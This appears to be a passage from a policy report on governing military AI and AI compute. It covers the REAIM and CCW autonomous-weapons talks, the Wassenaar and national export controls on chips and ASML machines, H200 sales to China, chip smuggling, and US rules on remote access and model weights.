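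Vaguer texts had wider support at the AI summits, but at REAIM support fell even though the drafters left out the contentious parts. Wording evidently matters less than whether the largest powers want to be seen agreeing with the others at the time.

RSIS thinks REAIM is still relevant without either superpower, because middle powers created it and can keep it going, but nobody had announced a fourth conference by the end of the one in A Coruña. The Netherlands and South Korea also took some of REAIM's ideas to the UN General Assembly, which passed resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025 and arranged an informal exchange among all member states in Geneva for June 2026.

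### The autonomous weapons talks

Only the talks on autonomous weapons, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), have come close to negotiating a treaty on military AI. The CCW is a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary devices and blinding lasers through separate protocols. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving the strike. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that the person who activates such a weapon may not know which target it will hit, or when. The laws of war already apply to these weapons, but states have not agreed on a protocol that says which of them to ban and how to restrict the others.

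After more than a decade of discussion, support for a protocol was broad. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted in a UN General Assembly committee for a resolution calling for negotiations. The CCW's expert group had agreed in September on elements for a possible instrument, but left open whether it should be binding. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes the mandate that the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer then drafted for the CCW's November review conference. It provided for 15 days of negotiation in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028.

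The conference takes decisions by consensus, so a single objection is enough to block one. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the wording through the final days. Løvold campaigns for a treaty and is not neutral, but his account of how the text changed is the most detailed one available:

1. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028.
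2. By Thursday evening, all the operative parts were in square brackets, which mark wording that is still in dispute. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate".
3. From Friday afternoon into the night, the proposal shrank from a "framework protocol" to an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.
4. At about two on Saturday morning, the text proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
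5. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Russia reportedly objected to both phrases dropped in the last step. According to the Swiss broadcaster RTS, cited in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the United States also opposed binding rules. The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol.

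In News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calls the result a "significant achievement" that keeps a binding treaty possible, though the Secretary-General had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Before the conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) had accused some states of using the consensus rule to block progress. Nakamitsu is right that the mandate is stronger than another round of open discussion, because the experts must now produce a text. But the same states can block that text in 2028, and the conference removed the only wording on what the text should contain.

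Each CCW protocol binds only the states that accept it, and 20 acceptances bring one into force. Russia could decline to ratify a protocol, but it still fights hard over the text, most likely because a protocol can hurt a state that stays outside it. Critics would have a standard for judging Russian weapons, the rules might become customary law over time, and arms manufacturers in member states might stop supplying parts. Russia can prevent these effects by vetoing the text, but not by refusing to ratify it.

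Because the CCW decides by consensus, a reluctant state can block a treaty before it reaches ratification. Under the Council of Europe's AI convention, such a state can stay out while others go ahead. States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as they did for anti-personnel mines in the 1990s, and Løvold concludes that they will now have to. The resulting rules would be stricter, but Russia and the United States would probably not be parties to them.

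### Do non-binding texts prepare the way for law or take its place?

Supporters of non-binding texts see them as a step toward binding law. They argue that governments can agree on principles quickly, get used to them, and write them into a treaty or statute once they know what works. Okolo and Raji describe the African Union's 2024 AI strategy as non-binding guidance that lays the foundation for a binding regional instrument. Principles in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights became binding law in a similar way, though it took decades.

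The clearest AI example of a non-binding text shaping binding law is the OECD's definition of an "AI system". The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted a non-binding recommendation on AI in 2019 and revised its definition in 2023. The EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention both use nearly the same words, and companies in the 27 EU countries now have legal duties that depend on them. Something similar happened after the Seoul summit, where 16 AI companies promised to publish plans for handling severe risks. In 2025 California required large developers to publish such plans, and the law's preamble mentions the companies' voluntary frameworks and the uneven quality of their reporting. Some of those frameworks are older than the Seoul promise, however, so the summit deserves only part of the credit.

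Critics reply that governments can point to a declaration instead of passing a law. A minister who has endorsed 20 principles on military AI can answer a question about killer robots without accepting any limit on them. Each new declaration also takes up some of diplomats' limited time. Natorski describes a paradox in which hundreds of frameworks exist but only a few states consistently take part in the most important ones. RSIS, which is sympathetic to REAIM, suggests that a fourth conference should work on implementing existing outcome documents instead of writing new ones.

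Golpayegani and colleagues hold a position between the two. They argue that the voluntary texts had limited practical effect because they created no legal obligations, and that the EU passed the AI Act partly in response.

The claim that declarations replace law needs evidence that a government would have accepted binding rules if the softer option had not existed. The autonomous weapons talks offer the best test, because governments considered a binding protocol and a weaker alternative in the same week. The talks suggest that Russia would have blocked the protocol anyway, and that without the weaker mandate there would have been no agreement. The claim is more plausible for governments between the supporters and opponents of binding rules, which might have pressed harder for a treaty outside the CCW if the conference had ended with nothing. The claim that declarations prepare the way for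 law is better supported, but mainly where a legislature already intended to act. The EU, for example, borrowed the OECD's definition after deciding to regulate. No government that opposed binding rules on AI weapons appears to have changed its mind because of a REAIM text.

Changes in national policy follow the same pattern. The American military has had rules on autonomous weapons since 2012 and updated them in January 2023, weeks before the first REAIM conference, so the United States was endorsing there what its military already did. The best-documented change to come out of the summits is the creation of government institutes that test advanced AI models. Britain and the United States announced theirs around the Bletchley summit, although Britain's grew out of an existing task force. South Korea's is easier to trace to a summit, and a host has more reason than its guests to keep a summit's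 promises. The South Korean government promised an institute when it hosted the Seoul meeting, where leaders endorsed cooperation among such bodies, and opened it in November 2024 with its own staff.

Two of these governments have since changed their approach. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and narrowed its focus to crime and national security. The United States followed in June, renaming its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both bodies still test models, and neither government had to notify anyone or withdraw from an agreement to make these changes.

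## Export controls on AI chips and chipmaking machines

Under export controls, a firm that ships a listed chip without a licence breaks its own country's law, and prosecutors can charge it. Its government, however, can usually drop the licence requirement without breaking any treaty.

### Common lists, separate licences

The Wassenaar Arrangement is the broadest political understanding on exports of advanced technology. It began work in 1996 as the successor to COCOM, a committee through which 17 states had restricted trade with the Soviet bloc. The arrangement's 42 members include the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Russia, but not China or Taiwan. Members agree by consensus on lists of weapons and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and each member controls the listed items under its own law.

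The common rules cover only the lists. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* calls the decision to allow or refuse an export "the sole responsibility of each Participating State". Two members can therefore make opposite decisions on the same buyer's orders for the same listed machine without breaching the arrangement. Members report some of their sales and refusals every six months, so a government may learn that another member has sold what it refused to sell, but it cannot veto the sale.

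The consensus rule makes the lists slow to change. *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that adding a new technology can take up to three years. The arrangement has no procedure for expelling a member, and Russia would have a vote on any proposal to create one. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, attributes the failure of several additions to a Russian veto. Members keep their deliberations confidential, so outsiders depend on what governments choose to disclose.

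The Wassenaar Arrangement still works for less contentious goods. In December 2025 its members updated the control-list entries for lasers, cameras, parachutes and ceramic composites, according to the *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). The statement mentions no change to controls on advanced chips or the machines that make them.

### Matching controls outside Wassenaar

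France, Britain, Canada, Italy and Spain tightened their national export controls between February and August 2024. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan followed on three consecutive days in September, and Norway in October. Most of the new rules covered quantum computers, equipment for making advanced chips, or both.

The American rule also gave other governments a reason to match it. According to Covington's *US Implements Plurilateral Export Controls Framework and Additional Controls* (2024), the rule imposed worldwide controls on certain technologies but let exporters send them to partner countries with equivalent controls without applying for a licence. CSIS counted eleven countries, nine in Europe plus Japan and Australia, that had adopted or announced such controls.

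In September 2025, the European Commission adopted a new export control list for the whole EU, which took effect that November. It included chipmaking equipment and advanced computing circuits that Russia had kept off the Wassenaar list, according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025). Before then, more than half of the member states had added national controls to the common EU list. A trader could buy a machine in a state that controlled it, move it freely to one that did not, and export it from there.

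The Commission has little power to create controls by itself because the member states, not the EU, belong to Wassenaar. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* (2025) notes that the Commission could act here because those states had endorsed the items. Coalitions like these move faster than Wassenaar because fewer governments have to agree, but they leave out some of its members, such as India.

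### Chipmaking machines: three governments, three sets of rules

A few companies in three countries make most of the equipment that an advanced chip factory needs. The best known is the Dutch firm ASML, whose lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns, and it makes most of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Tokyo Electron in Japan and Applied Materials in the United States make tools for other steps in chipmaking.

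The Netherlands has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a commentary by Amuse on X, an opponent of new American legislation, describes how this happened. An EUV machine bound for a Chinese customer contained too little American content for Washington to block the sale, so the US secretary of state raised it with the Dutch prime minister, and the Dutch let the export licence lapse.

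The United States imposed much wider controls on 7 October 2022, without its allies. In January 2023 it reached an understanding with the Netherlands and Japan. The three governments did not publish it, and each then wrote its own rules.

| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| First broad controls | 7 October 2022 | 1 September 2023 | 23 July 2023 |
| Equipment covered | Tools for advanced chips, with older DUV machines added in October 2023 | EUV since 2019; ASML's NXT:2000i and newer DUV machines from 2023; the NXT:1970i and 1980i from 7 September 2024 | 23 types of tool, including some for cleaning, etching and lithography; more from September 2024 |
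| Destinations | Mainly China and other embargoed countries | Everywhere outside the EU | Everywhere, with easier licences for 42 countries |
| Servicing in China | Americans need a licence to support advanced chip production | Licences for certain parts and software, but no general ban | No general ban |

Japan and the Netherlands introduced their controls later than the United States, so Chinese chipmakers could freely order Japanese tools for nine months after the American rule and Dutch tools for almost eleven. ASML continued to deliver some of its newer DUV machines under Dutch licences until the end of 2023.

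A second gap was that the Dutch rule of 2023 did not cover two older machines, the NXT:1970i and 1980i, which Chinese factories could use to make fairly advanced chips. In October 2023 the United States claimed the right to license their export through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). For almost a year, their Dutch manufacturer needed American permission to send them to certain Chinese factories. In September 2024 the Dutch government extended its rule to cover the machines and took over the licensing.

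ASML's sales to China surged despite controls on its best machines. In January 2024, the company told investors that it expected to get no licences for the NXT:2000i and newer models and to lose 10 to 15 per cent of its equipment sales to China, according to Mint's *US-China tech war*. Instead, China's share of its equipment sales rose from about 15 per cent in 2022 to 40 per cent in 2024, because Chinese firms were buying every DUV machine they still could. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026) cites an estimate that Chinese factories now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023.

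Servicing remains the widest gap. When the American rule took effect in 2022, ASML told its American employees to stop working with Chinese customers, but its other engineers could carry on. Lithography machines need constant maintenance, so restricting servicing would affect the machines China already has, which a ban on new sales can't do.

Even compliance with the EUV ban is hard to verify to everyone's satisfaction. In June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML that the US government believed an EUV machine could be operating in China. ASML denied it (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*).

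### How American rules reach foreign companies

The United States can restrict some chip exports from allied countries without their consent. Nvidia, an American company, designs the leading AI chips, but TSMC makes them in Taiwan. A foreign direct product rule extends American licensing requirements to goods made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment, which almost every advanced chip factory uses. TSMC may therefore need permission from Washington before it sells a powerful chip to a Chinese customer, whatever Taiwanese law requires.

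The United States used such a rule against the Chinese company Huawei in 2020 and has since applied others to advanced chips in general. Unlike a treaty, these rules work without the other state's consent. They place duties on companies, which obey because they need American tools, parts or customers. They reduce the damage a hold-out government can do, as long as its companies depend on the United States.

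In December 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the approach to chipmaking machines. It exempted more than 30 allied countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, so those governments kept control of their own exports.

A bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would extend controls to most of the DUV machines not yet controlled and give allies a deadline for adopting rules with the same effect. If allies missed the deadline, the United States would impose its own rules. The Senate version set the deadline at 150 days, with a possible extension of 90 days, and the House version set it at 240 days.

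The Dutch government and the European Commission oppose a US bill to curb ASML's sales. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports that the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November 2026 that his country "will not be dictated to". The Dutch are open to cooperating with Washington on chips, but prefer to decide on licences case by case. *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that Sjoerdsma signed up to Pax Silica, an American-led supply pact, in June while lobbying against the bill.

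By 4 December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the defence act that Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that, as a concession, toolmakers would need American permission to service restricted machines, whereas an earlier draft had banned servicing outright.

Downs and his colleagues would expect a penalty like this, since deeper cooperation needs heavier penalties. But this one falls on partners that have already restricted their own sales, and ASML has more to lose than most American firms. ASML's finance chief estimated that a full servicing ban would cut its revenue by 14 to 15 per cent, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026).

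### The AI Diffusion Rule

The United States began restricting AI chip exports to China in October 2022 and tightened the controls a year later. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three groups and would have applied worldwide.

| Group | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Closest allies | The United States and 18 partners, including Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan | Few restrictions |
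| Middle group | Most other countries, including Poland, Switzerland, India and Singapore | Licences, with a national cap equal to about 50,000 leading chips over three years; more for approved data-centre operators |
| Embargoed | China, Russia and others under US arms embargoes, and Macau | Near-automatic refusal |

The rule also controlled model weights for the first time. A company would have needed a licence to send a model's weights to most countries outside the first group if the model was trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The clause applied only to closed models, whose weights are not published, so anyone could still release weights for public download.

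The caps split the EU, with ten member states in the first group and 17 in the middle one, even though goods move freely between them. Governments in the middle group had reason to feel punished, since most were there only because they were not among Washington's closest allies. The rule might have led some of them to tighten their own controls in order to join the first group, but it did not last long enough to test this.

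On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The replacement took 18 months, during which the old rule remained in the regulations and companies were unsure which parts still applied. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the United States rescinded most of the old rule on 19 November 2026, including the control on model weights. The government kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

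The new rule drops the national caps and focuses on countries where officials think chips are being diverted. It requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. Officials can add more countries. The rule also restricts data centres abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Washington has threatened import restrictions against governments that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

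### Selling chips to China, with permission

The United States loosened controls on China while it was tightening them on some other countries. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier rules, but within four months it was granting those licences. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, a far more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers.

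A formal rule followed in January 2026, replacing near-automatic refusal with case-by-case review. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), shipments to China could not exceed half the number sold to American customers, buyers had to be screened, and a laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. The chips passed through the United States on their way from Taiwan, and the country charged a 25 per cent tariff on them. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

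Beijing itself then delayed the sales because it wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible. The first chips for ByteDance and Tencent arrived in August under individual Chinese import licences, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). The US was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, and Beijing wanted most of them kept outside the mainland.

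Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval. These figures are hard to reconcile, because $2.4 billion spread over 600,000 chips is $4,000 each, a small fraction of an H200's price. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of those chips as sales, or the estimate is too high.

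On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China and gave no reason. Congress may soon pass the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of chips at the level of Blackwell, the generation after the H200's, for at least 18 months. Its leaders have attached the act to the same defence package as the MATCH Act. As of 4 December, none of these bills had become law.

### How many chips get through

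Chips are small and valuable, and a shipment can change hands several times. Evasion usually involves intermediaries in third countries and false statements about the final customer. Nobody has a reliable count of the chips that reach China this way.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published the best-known estimate of AI chip smuggling into China in June 2025. Its researchers used press reports and other public evidence to conclude that smugglers had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The top of the range is more than ten times the bottom, so the estimate is better evidence that many chips were smuggled than of the exact number. The Financial Times used sales contracts, company filings and interviews, and found that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had entered China in three months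 of 2025.

Legal sales could exceed these amounts. If all ten approved buyers had been allowed to buy 100,000 H200s each, the total would have been about seven times the think tank's central estimate for a year of smuggling.

Court cases prove that smuggling happens but reveal little about its scale. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced guilty pleas by a Houston company and its owner in a scheme involving at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025, alleging that they misled suppliers about where servers worth about $390 million would go. Singapore's government has said it has no legal duty to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so prosecutors there need an offence other than breaking those controls.

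Nvidia long played down the diversion of its chips to China. On 1 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to Congress under oath that some of its chips had reached the country, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. He maintained that the company had obeyed the law and had never sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them.

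Trade figures are weaker evidence of the same thing, because they don't distinguish chips later sent on to China from chips that stayed in the importing country. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips as controls on China tightened. Some of those chips probably went on to China, but many are in local data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, which appeared to be legal at the time.

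Enforcement abroad is limited. In 2025 the United States had one export control officer to cover all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Staffing figures for the region's own licensing agencies are harder to find, so it is difficult to tell whether a government there has too few inspectors or little interest in enforcement. Malaysia, at least, has required permits since July 2025 for exporting or transshipping powerful American AI chips, and in November 2026 its trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

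Technology may partly make up for the lack of inspectors. The Chip Security Act, the third bill in the defence package, would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for tracking their location or monitoring inventory. Nvidia and other firms had called tracking untested and perhaps infeasible, but days before Huang's public hearing, Nvidia announced that foreign companies renting out its chips would have to install software that can track them.

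### Do uneven controls slow China down?

The strongest evidence that the existing controls work comes from China's factories. Without EUV machines, a chipmaker has to print fine patterns in several passes with DUV machines, which is slow and wastes silicon. Industry insiders cited by Hindustan Times think only about 40 per cent of the resulting chips work, compared with the usual 80 per cent. A Bernstein analyst said Chinese chipmakers could not shrink their circuits further with their present tools. The article opposes the MATCH Act, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the controls' effect.

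EUV machines have been the easiest to control because one company makes them and one government licenses them. Controls on DUV machines came late and in stages, and Chinese firms stockpiled machines between stages. IO+ reports that two Chinese memory-chip makers have enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. Partial controls can still raise a rival's costs, and Chinese companies probably would not have paid smugglers for chips or rented them abroad if they had equally good ones at home.

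Critics reply that the controls have pushed China to build its own industry while costing allied companies the sales that pay for their research. Chinese suppliers had less than a tenth of their home market for chipmaking tools in 2021 and more than a quarter in 2026. ASML earned 33 per cent of its revenue in China in 2025, but 19 per cent in the first nine months of 2026. If ASML had to stop servicing its machines in China, a local competitor could hire its staff and study the equipment.

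China was already spending heavily on self-sufficiency before 2022, so the controls can't explain all of that growth. The H200 episode also weakens Huang's argument that keeping Nvidia out gives Huawei a protected home market. When the US allowed the chips to be exported to China, the Chinese government itself protected Huawei by keeping most of them out. It may have done so because, after years of American controls, it no longer wanted to depend on American chips. In that case, lifting the controls now would not undo their effect.

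Lost sales hurt some firms more than others. The bank Jefferies forecast that November's rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's interim chief executive replied that the rule would not reduce total revenue, because other customers were waiting for the same chips. A toolmaker without waiting customers can't easily sell its machines elsewhere.

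On this evidence, the narrow EUV ban has helped the countries that imposed it more than it has hurt them. The case for extending controls to nearly all DUV machines is weaker. Many of these machines are already in China, and they have many uses besides AI, such as making 28-nanometre chips, an older type common in cars and household electronics. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips.

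### When the leading exporter changes its mind

The Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of chipmaking machines largely to keep China from making advanced AI chips. In December 2025 the United States agreed to allow sales of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia could then sell finished chips to the potential customers of Chinese factories, while ASML still could not sell those factories its better machines. IO+ reports that critics of the MATCH Act have pointed to this inconsistency.

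Partner countries cannot easily follow such a reversal. The Dutch and Japanese controls are national regulations with their own amendment procedures, and a government that dropped them in response would risk American retaliation under the foreign direct product rule. Its companies also might not get their customers back, because a Chinese factory that has adapted its production to a local tool has little reason to switch again.

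Reversals also make the next request for alignment less convincing. A government that had rewritten its rules to win better treatment under the AI Diffusion Rule would have gained nothing over one that waited, so the sensible response is to delay or ask for compensation in advance. Unlike the governments that Simmons and Hopkins studied, the American president had not staked his reputation on a treaty, so he could change course on the H200 without breaking a promise that anyone could cite.

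The bills before Congress would partly address this. A president would find it harder to trade away a statutory ban on chip sales in talks with Beijing, so allies could rely more on the United States to give up sales alongside them. But the bills would also give allies less freedom to decide how far to restrict their own exports, which is why the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, planned to raise the MATCH Act with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

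## Rented compute, model weights and online model access compared with other controlled goods

A licence for shipments restrains a buyer who needs the goods at home, but a Chinese company can train a model on an Nvidia chip by renting the chip in a data centre abroad. It can also download the weights of a model that someone else has trained, or use a model through an API, and customs officers see none of these transactions.

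### Renting chips in another country

INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, rented servers in Indonesia with about 2,300 Nvidia chips that it could not legally have imported. The Wall Street Journal uncovered the deal, worth about $100 million, according to Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*. The Indonesian operator bought the chips only after finding its Chinese customer. Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly also trained their Qwen and Doubao models in rented data centres in South-East Asia.

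Several governments had some authority over the INF Tech deal. Indonesia, as host, could have inspected the data centre or required its operator to vet customers. If an American or Japanese company had run the site, that company's home government could have regulated it as well. China could have forbidden INF Tech to rent the chips, but it had no reason to, because the American controls are meant to hold back Chinese companies. The United States claimed licensing power over the chips through its foreign direct product rules, although it had no officials at the data centre.

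If the country hosting a data centre doesn't regulate it, a foreign provider's home government can. If neither acts, the country that controls the chip supply can still threaten to block further sales. Weak controls in a host country can do more damage than weak controls at a port, because a smuggler has to get each server into China, while a data centre in Indonesia can serve customers in any country as soon as it opens. But the data centre can't rent out more chips than it has, and to get more it needs suppliers that are subject to US control.

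### How American law treats remote access

For years, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told companies that renting out computing power was not an export. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) traces this view through three advisory opinions. In 2009 BIS decided that a company supplying computing capacity does not export the data its customers create with it. In 2014 it added that customers who use software online without downloading it do not receive an export. BIS reasoned that the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology.

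This caused little trouble until the chip controls of October 2022. A year later, BIS extended the controls to chips sent to third countries "for an entity" based in China or Macau, but National Law Review notes that BIS did not expressly mention renting.

BIS (2026) presented the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 as bringing remote access into line with the existing limits on physical shipments. The licence requirement still applies to the hardware, not to the rental of compute. An exporter needs a licence, whatever the destination, if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that gives certain companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau, China or another country under an American arms embargo.

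A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 750 H100s. Developers often train models with 16-bit numbers, which an H100 handles at half its 8-bit speed. If 750 H100s ran at 40 per cent of that 16-bit speed, a common rate in training, they would deliver about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP a second, or 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. They would need more than ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the size at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights. INF Tech's newer chips together came to roughly seven times the threshold.

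WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the compute threshold "notably low", because the Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. The threshold is low for a cloud business with many Chinese customers, but high enough that small research projects fall below it. BIS counts "linked" data centres that share work as a single unit, which makes it harder to avoid the limit by splitting one large training run between sites. A company that runs separate jobs at several unconnected sites could probably still stay below the limit at each. The rule also exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those in online shops.

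The rule covers chips that are already abroad. If a data centre in Malaysia starts renting a large block of existing chips to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a licence, even though the chips have not moved. Data centres that were already providing this much compute have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", according to the rule's text as quoted by Morrison Foerster. BIS threatens to restrict future purchases because it cannot easily seize servers in Malaysia.

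#### Knowing the customer

Banks must check who their customers are, and American officials have wanted cloud companies to do the same. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large AI models that could assist cyberattacks. It had not finalised the proposal when the Biden administration ended a year later. The proposal would have covered foreign providers only if they resold American services.

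The 2026 rule affects foreign data centres through the exporters that supply them. An exporter must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including whether Chinese companies own them indirectly. Law firms disagree about what happens if the data centre refuses to answer. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* calls the refusal a red flag that the exporter must resolve before shipping, while WilmerHale reads the rule as presuming that the exporter knows of a violation. Under either reading, a Malaysian operator that wants chips has to collect information about its customers even if Malaysian law does not require it.

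Nvidia has adopted a simpler test. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reported on 17 November that the company would stop selling to buyers that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese firms. BIS uses the same fraction when it interprets its 2023 controls, but the new threshold is an absolute amount, so the two tests can conflict. A data centre that rents a tenth of its 100,000 H100s to Chinese companies would pass Nvidia's test but reach about thirteen times the new threshold. A data centre with only 500 chips, all rented to a Chinese company, would fail Nvidia's test but fall below the new threshold.

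#### Whether BIS has the power

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. The bill would let BIS require licences when foreigners use controlled items over a network, if the commerce secretary finds that the use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. BIS would decide which items and users to cover. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supports the bill's aim but argues that the Senate's version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

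The Senate had not passed the bill by mid-November. Eastland reported on 4 December that congressional leaders had instead put remote-access provisions into the AI Overwatch Act, one of the three chip bills attached to the defence package. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described a draft that would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to those chips.

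BIS therefore issued its rule without the statute that was supposed to authorise it. Senator Dave McCormick, a sponsor of the Senate bill, had argued that BIS "has no authority to require a license" for remote access. WilmerHale notes that BIS itself had lobbied for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed a change in the law. A data centre operator facing a penalty would cite both, although Congress has exempted export rules from most ordinary judicial review.

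BIS also claims that some of these rentals have been illegal since 2023, because a chip installed mainly for a Chinese remote user was already "for" that user. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deals contestable, and they are hard to reconcile with the older opinions, which companies had relied on for more than a decade. The new rule gives clearer notice for future rentals, but a host government asked to help punish past ones could fairly reply that its companies had no way of knowing they were illegal.

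### Copies of a model

Transferring a model's weights only requires copying a file, and the original stays where it was. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly online. Meta asked websites to remove the copies but could not get them all back. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military tool on a later Llama model, although Meta's licence prohibited military use.

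Before a model's weights are released, the developer's home state has most of the authority over them. It can require a licence to send the weights abroad, or make the developer protect them from theft. If it does neither, other governments can't stop the release. Afterwards, each copy falls under the law of the state where it is stored. The state where a website is hosted can order the site to delete the file, and a user's home state can ban people from running the model, but enforcing that ban would mean searching private computers.

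According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), when the United States dropped the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, it also removed the matching foreign direct product rule, under which it had claimed jurisdiction over some models trained abroad. Neither the control nor the rule covered published weights. Published software and technology have long been exempt from American export rules, and the Wassenaar lists contain a similar exemption. Requiring a licence for something anyone can already download would achieve nothing, and requiring one for publication itself would restrict scientists and raise free speech questions.

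The United States struggled to control the export of encryption software. After the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released his encryption program PGP in 1991 and copies spread abroad, prosecutors investigated him for years over a possible breach of export controls. By the time they dropped the case in 1996, people all over the world were using the program.

The EU treats making listed software or technology available online to someone outside the Union as an export, but its list does not include model weights. The AI Act exempts developers of open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks, but may still publish the models.

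Alibaba publishes the weights of many Qwen models. If it did train some of them in South-East Asia, a country with lax rules supplied the compute, and Alibaba then released the resulting models to everyone, including users in countries that restrict both chips and rentals. Restraint by other states would have made no difference to those users. They would still need chips to run a published model, and it would fall behind newer ones within months. But if the model is good at finding software flaws, it remains just as good at finding them after a better model appears.

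### Models that stay on the provider's machines

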